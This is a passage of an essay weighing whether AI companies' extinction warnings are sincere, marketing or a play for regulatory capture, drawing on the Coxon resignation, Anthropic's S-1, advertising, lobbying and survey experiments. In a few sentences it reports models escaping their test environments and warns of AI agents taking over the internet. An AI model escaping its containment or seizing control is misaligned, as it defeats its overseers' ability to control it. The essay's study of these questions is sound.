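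Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, doubts the story for a different reason in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", but says Coxon belonged to the effective altruism movement before he joined either company and was not an ordinary programmer who became frightened by his work. The movement tries to do the most good per dollar and funds much of the work on AI risk. Goertzel cites a 2021 fellowship at a London college for people who want to change politics and a 2022 scholarship from one of the movement's main funders, though he calls the scholarship's exact amount "online gossip". He concludes that Coxon went into the industry to change it, and that a network of activists helped him time and publicise his exit.

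Goertzel has some evidence for Coxon's history, but his claim that the publicity was coordinated is mostly an inference from its timing and from career advice that the movement gives to everybody. Marcus also warns that other people were spreading falsehoods about Coxon that week, some of them about how long he had worked at Anthropic. Even if Goertzel is entirely right, the publicity came from people who want to slow the AI companies down, not from Anthropic's marketing department. Goertzel does mention that Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funds the foundation, was an early investor in Anthropic, but paying for such publicity would be an indirect way to raise the company's share price.

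It is much harder to tell what a company has sacrificed, because outsiders can't look up the profit on an unreleased product the way they can look up a vesting date. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on the world's most pressing problems, argued that withholding Claude Mythos Preview was "quite a costly" decision for Anthropic, because selling it might have pushed annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against Credulous AI Hype* replies that Wiblin gives no source for this estimate, and that Anthropic may have been building excitement about a model that wasn't ready, in which case holding it back would have cost nothing.

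### Wouldn't it be a stupid plan?

A company that tells people its product may kill them gives them a reason to ban it. Within a day of Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause in AI development as well as his proposed ban on superintelligence, on the grounds that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future (Fortune, 2026). The timing was also bad for AI companies, because a backlash over data centres, electricity bills and jobs had already made AI a central issue in the November elections (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

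The critics answer that fear has not harmed the companies so far. According to the picture caption on Richard Seymour's essay in Jacobin, it "hasn't hurt business", and Marcus writes that whenever the doomers scream, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". Kayser-Bril's account of Ursula von der Leyen and the AI Act also supports this. None of this proves that fear raised the money, but to answer Alexander on this point the critics only need to show that a ban has looked unlikely, as it did until September 2026.

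Still, warning of extinction works as a sales tactic only if investors take the warning seriously enough to be impressed while lawmakers dismiss it as the sort of thing chief executives say. An executive who noticed this happening might keep giving the warning, but it's difficult to imagine him choosing the tactic at the start, when he could have promised only benefits, such as a cure for cancer.

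Krueger's explanation is less flattering than Alexander's and probably more realistic. He told the committee that the executives are scared of what they are building and want something to stop the race, but don't believe that anything can. He thinks they also want "to make tons of money", and that some of them would like AI to replace humanity. Krueger is hardly an advocate for the industry, since he wants governments to cut off the supply of AI chips.

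### What is left of the charge

The deliberate version doesn't explain why people in general warn about extinction, because a wish to sell AI doesn't account for the views of Amodei in 2013, Bengio, Coxon or half of Grace's respondents. It may still explain particular statements by particular executives. Krueger concedes that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate "to hype up their product or something", and even an executive who sincerely believes in the risk can be tempted to do so if he has shares to sell.

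This evidence barely weakens the effect version, because most of it is about what people believe and hardly any is about sales. Alexander's "all of these stories are clearly false" therefore goes too far. Without contradicting himself, Marcus accepts that at least some companies really believe their warnings, says that a decade of such talk has made them richer and more powerful anyway, and thinks the warnings are wrong. He thinks they are wrong because he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how a superintelligent machine would kill every last human.

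Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer object to the charge from the left. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, they agree that the industry exaggerates constantly, but point out that calling a tool hype is a technical claim that the tool can't do what its seller promises. A tool can do harm whether or not it works as promised. Their example is software that the US government uses to find foreign students whose visas it might cancel over things they have posted online. If the software picks out the wrong people, everyone is more frightened of speaking, which suits a government that wants less speech. Similarly, an employer can use the mere threat of replacement by AI to hold down wages. A company's announcement that its AI will take over office work is therefore a threat to office workers as well as an advertisement to investors.

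Blix and Glimmer write that even when a sales pitch is a lie, finding that out is only the beginning of the work. Their subject is politics and pay. They don't argue that AI might cause extinction, and they don't believe that today's models plot or scheme. But their reasoning also applies to anyone who stops worrying about a warning once they recognise it as a sales pitch.

### A motive to warn doesn't make the danger unreal

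Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer readers' questions on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One question is whether this is "all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status", and they answer that executives' schemes have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. They are right about the machines, but a warning from somebody who knows the technology can still be evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the person would be to give the warning if there were no danger.

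Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Out of 1,000 possible worlds that fit what you know, AI is then dangerous in 100 and safe in 900. Now a chief executive with shares to sell issues a warning. Suppose you think he would be 90% likely to do so if the danger were real, and 80% likely if it weren't, because warnings are good for business. He would then warn in 90 of the dangerous worlds and 720 of the safe ones. The danger is real in 90 of those 810 worlds, or about 11%, so his warning has barely changed your estimate.

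A researcher who loses money by warning is less likely to warn than someone who profits from it, but the researcher's choice depends more on whether the danger is real. Suppose the researcher has a 60% chance of warning if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. Out of 100 dangerous worlds and 900 safe ones, you would hear the warning in 60 dangerous worlds and 180 safe ones, so your estimate of the danger would rise from 10% to 60 in 240, or 25%.

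The executive's warning is almost no evidence of danger, but it isn't a reason to lower the estimate below 10% either. It would be one only if he were more likely to warn when AI is safe than when it is dangerous. That could be true in an industry where firms with deadly products kept quiet, as the cigarette companies did, and firms with harmless products boasted that theirs were deadly. Anyone who takes an AI company's warning as a sign of safety is assuming something like this, usually without noticing.

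The warnings also aren't independent evidence. Goertzel's account of Coxon matters more here than it did to the question of marketing. If Coxon already feared extinction before he worked at an AI company, his resignation shows how strongly he holds that fear, but not that anything he saw inside persuaded him. Many of the people who issue these warnings have read the same books and worked in the same few offices, so the tenth warning adds much less evidence than the first.

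Jones complains that Coxon offered little detail about how extinction would happen. That is a better objection than the one about marketing, because it would apply equally to someone with nothing to gain. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, similarly says the debate about existential risk is on "very poor footing", partly because people use the term for very different things. But it credits Hubinger with at least saying plainly that he meant the death of all humans.

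## What AI companies tell investors, customers and lawmakers

If extinction warnings are a sales tool, they should be prominent in advertisements and investor documents, especially when a company is raising money, and competitors should copy them. If the warnings are mostly sincere, they should be more prominent in interviews than in advertisements, come mainly from companies founded by people worried about AI, and increase as the models get stronger. If the aim is regulatory capture, the companies that warn should support new rules, or at least rules that would hurt their competitors more.

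A sincere executive still has products to sell and would keep extinction out of commercials. A cynical one might do the same after deciding that fear works in newspapers but not on television. Even so, if the people whose job is selling AI avoid the subject, that is some evidence against the claim that companies deliberately use extinction warnings as marketing.

### Advertisements

Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Those he describes invite viewers to have AI organise their book clubs, write their children's fan letters and handle their eulogies. He explains that a deeply unpopular technology won't sell until it seems acceptably authentic. That sounds right, but it fits poorly with his other argument, that people will adopt AI only if it seems "kill us all" good. If companies agreed with that second argument,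 they would presumably make AI look dangerous in their commercials.

In April 2026, the magazine Mother Jones described several AI advertising campaigns and summed up their message as "you have nothing to fear". In one ChatGPT ad, a young man cooks pasta for a date, using a recipe meant to show that he likes her but is playing it cool. Anthropic's commercial for Claude comes closest to evoking doom. It opens with a falling piano, a blackout and an ambulance while a voice repeats that there has never been a worse time, then shows people dancing and climbing while the voice says there has never been a better one.

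IBM had a similar problem in the 1950s, when people associated its computers with nuclear weapons. It hired the designers Charles and Ray Eames to make friendly films about computers, rather than advertising the connection as proof of power, and kept them on for almost twenty years.

One AI company, Artisan, did use a threat in its advertising. In October 2024 the company, which sells software for automating business tasks, put up billboards around San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans". But the threat was to jobs rather than human survival, and an employer who wants to cut payroll can see how the software would help.

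The accusers can reply that companies don't need to pay to spread fear when newspapers report their warnings for free. But OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, doesn't seem to regard fear as an asset. In an April 2026 memo to staff, which was also meant to raise morale, she wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that "Our positive message will win over time". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, which reports the memo, adds that Anthropic's latest annualised revenue figure was $30 billion and OpenAI's was $25 billion, though Dresser disputed Anthropic's accounting. If Anthropic was selling fear, doing so hadn't ruined its business.

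### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its IPO filing, the S-1, on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, and no other company in modern history has gone to such "existential extremes".

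The length is weaker evidence than it looks. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and is not widely seen as a danger to humanity, came second in Mills's comparison with 50,400 words. Many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff or struggling to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing as saying that concerns "have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies build and run it without proper safeguards. An investor can't tell from this whether Anthropic's management shares the concern. Evan Hubinger had been far blunter less than seven weeks earlier.

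Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Mowshowitz takes extinction risk very seriously and wants Anthropic to be franker, but readers can check for themselves whether it uses the passive voice.

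US law makes this document harder to use as evidence for either side. The rule, reprinted in the National Law Review, requires a company selling shares to discuss the "material factors" that make the investment "speculative or risky". Investors can sue if a company leaves out something serious, so lawyers tend to put everything in. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, leaving out extinction would have been reckless. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called it "a doozy of a risk factor" that week and raised the question of how the lawyers would handle it. The passage is therefore not plain advertising, but it isn't strong evidence of sincerity either, because Anthropic didn't freely choose to include it.

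Anthropic did choose how strongly to word the risk. The law gives companies more reason to fear understating a risk than overstating one, so if Anthropic thought extinction would excite investors, it could have emphasized it here with unusually little legal danger. Instead, it wrote something milder than its own staff had posted on social media. This is at least weak evidence that the company didn't think extinction would attract investors, though a lawyer might have preferred the vague sentence anyway, since a frank one would sound terrible in court after an accident.

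The parts of the filing that the law didn't require support the accusation better. In a letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and that they started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The letter does present danger as a sign of AI's power and as a reason to prefer Anthropic. Ortutay says that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. But the danger in the letter is much vaguer than extinction, and the filing's opening paragraph promises faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases.

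Even the frightening passages in Anthropic's IPO filing focus on risks to the business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that after a catastrophic AI incident the whole insurance industry might not have "sufficient capacity" to cover the harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to people other than investors. That is a fair complaint about what the law requires, but the focus on investors also makes the filing badly suited to spreading doom.

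### Most technology executives don't warn

Hardly any of the big technology companies repeated the extinction warnings, though competitors copied ChatGPT within months. In June 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. His successor, Andy Jassy, praised AI's benefits to shareholders in April 2024 without mentioning extinction. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid.

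Jensen Huang has probably gained more from the AI boom than anyone, since his company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips. When a New Yorker writer admitted feeling some dread about humanity's future in 2023, Huang answered that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Investors raised Nvidia's value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out, without Huang warning them of extinction.

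Not every big company fits this pattern. Sundar Pichai of Google told a television interviewer in 2023 that humanity might lose control of AI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the statement on extinction. Microsoft and Amazon also have other things to sell, whereas a young company that makes only AI may need a bigger story. Still, Zuckerberg seems to have thought such warnings were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

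The warnings had not spread much by 2026 either. Altman, Amodei and Musk, the three men Lennard singled out for calling for a slowdown that September, had all been discussing the danger by 2015. The younger AI companies instead copied each other's claims to be safe. *AI Generated Business*, Merchant's (2024) report for the AI Now Institute, describes an "arms race" among new companies to present themselves as the safest, and gives Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence as the extreme case. His evidence suggests that the companies see commercial value in looking careful, which is easier to believe than the claim that they warn of extinction to sell their products.

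### Do the warnings follow the money?

Sam Altman's statements have changed more than anyone's. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He signed the extinction statement in May 2023. That November he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and in September 2024 he published an essay on the coming age of intelligence that didn't mention extinction. In 2025 he compared the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project. In April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, he wrote that fear of AI was "justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". In September 2026 he called for a slowdown.

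Altman's 2024 essay left out extinction, even though OpenAI was about to complete a funding deal. The deal closed early the next month and valued the company at $157 billion, in what was then the largest venture capital round ever. If warnings of extinction impressed investors, Altman had good reason to include one. But the models were also improving quickly in 2024, so the omission is just as hard to reconcile with the view that his alarm simply tracks what AI can do.

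A cynic could say that fear was useful to Altman early on, when OpenAI needed donors and idealistic researchers, and got in his way once it had customers. Merchant's report gives this some support. He quotes an email from Musk, sent shortly before OpenAI's launch, that proposed writing the announcement partly for the general public because "there is a lot of value to having the public root for us". He also argues that OpenAI's reputation as a careful guardian of AI later spared it the kind of backlash Google had suffered over a voice assistant. But in a private email in May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought almost certainly not. Musk, though, was a prospective funder who was already worried about AI.

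Merchant's main finding concerns the term "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI defines this as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He traced the term through OpenAI's announcements and found it most often at crucial moments in the company's fundraising:

- **April 2018.** OpenAI publishes a charter built around AGI, two months after announcing Musk's departure and a search for new funders.
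- **February and March 2019.** It holds back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, gets more attention than at any time since its launch, and a month later creates a company that can take investors' money.
- **July 2019.** It puts AGI in the headline when it announces a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.
- **January 2023.** It announces a $10 billion partnership with Microsoft and doesn't mention AGI.

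The last entry in Merchant's timeline is a problem because it is ten times the size of the deal before it, though he suggests that ChatGPT was by then serving as the advertising. A bigger problem is that promising AGI isn't the same as warning of extinction. Merchant points out that the July 2019 announcement moved away from safety and towards power, with promises about climate change, health care and education. His timeline is good evidence that OpenAI raised money with a grand vision of the future, but much weaker evidence that it did so with warnings about the end of the world. The exception is GPT-2, though the danger there was misuse of a text generator.

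He says it is "immaterial" whether the people involved believe in the risks, because the risks serve marketing purposes anyway. He therefore supports the effect version, but a list of dates can't show that investors would have given less without the word.

Dario Amodei's public warnings, by contrast, became more urgent. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go with AI, partly to answer his reputation as a doomer. In January 2026 he wrote that "Humanity needs to wake up". On 1 June, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). In September, two months before the company sold its shares, Amodei called for a slowdown and warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet.

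The dates alone make the suspicion reasonable, but that summer's news of models escaping from their test environments would alarm a sincere person too. Stronger models cost more to build, so companies raise more money just as their products become more frightening. Warnings would therefore get louder at the same time whether they were sincere or meant to sell products. A long period in which models improved but no company needed money, or the reverse, could distinguish the two explanations, but the AI industry hasn't had one.

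The call to slow down also committed Anthropic to less than it might seem. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that it will accept outside evaluators but won't slow its research unless the whole industry does. He adds that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. AI improving AI is what Hubinger said worried him. A company might take this position because it sincerely believes that stopping alone would be useless, or because it expects never to have to stop.

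### What the companies did about laws

California's SB 1047 was a bill to set safety standards for companies that build the most capable models. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The companies' opposition is hard to reconcile with the theory that they warn of extinction to get regulation. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's leaders had signed the extinction statement and Meta's hadn't, so ordinary dislike of regulation explains their shared position better than anything they believe or say about extinction.

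OpenAI later lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act, according to Platformer, Casey Newton's newsletter. When California considered SB 53, a bill requiring AI companies to be more open about safety, OpenAI had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of a nonprofit advocate who supported it. OpenAI said it was investigating whether Elon Musk was behind groups like the advocate's.

In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would protect AI companies from liability for serious harm as long as they published safety reports and didn't cause the harm "recklessly or intentionally". This is a kind of regulatory capture, but it would protect companies from the people they might injure rather than from competitors. It fits the view of the Montreal critics, who thought the companies wanted to keep regulators away, better than the idea that companies frighten lawmakers into licensing rules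 that limit competition.

Anthropic behaved differently. In July 2024 it asked for amendments to SB 1047, including weaker enforcement before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53. That law would be a poor way to keep small competitors out, because it puts its main duties on large developers, including Anthropic. Someone who suspects regulatory capture can still point out that Anthropic helped shape a law it then supported, and that a company already publishing safety reports loses little when others have to do the same.

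### How the warnings affect people who hear them

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The 10,800 participants were mostly in the United States, with some in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing particular outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

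People worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had seen. In the second experiment, the frightening headlines lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the ratings rose by a negligible 0.11. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so any bias she had would have worked against her finding.

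This is good evidence about the public, but Bender and Hanna were complaining about regulators. A survey participant can rate every danger highly, but a Senate committee that spends a morning on extinction has less time for wage theft. Nobody can use headlines to settle whether extinction warnings divert regulators in this way.

The experiments also bear on whether warnings make AI seem powerful. The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This shows that people became slightly more willing to believe what they had just read, but not that they became more interested in buying AI products. In one experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also asked about the "perceived power of AI" in general, which is more relevant to the marketing claim, but the article's main text gives no result for that question.

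Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for groups that want the public to press for AI regulation, concluded that warnings about existential risk "have not produced sustained mobilization". Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. This is some evidence against the idea that extinction warnings are especially persuasive, though a message that fails to mobilize voters might still impress corporate buyers.

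Studies of whether extinction warnings make people buy AI products or shares are hard to find, if any exist. A simple one wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could show some corporate buyers an executive's warning before a product demonstration, show others only the demonstration, and compare what they would pay. Until somebody does this, the claim that warnings have this effect rests mostly on plausible stories.

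Anthropic reports that its public positions can lose it business. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was still fighting that in court when it filed its S-1. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, though these were possible losses, not measured ones. By refusing the Pentagon, Anthropic appears to have risked business for a belief about surveillance and weapons, not about extinction.

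Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares lower because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance profit against the long-term benefit of humanity. But Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and that the price closed 17% higher on the first day. The prospectus's warning plainly didn't frighten investors away, though it may not have attracted any either.
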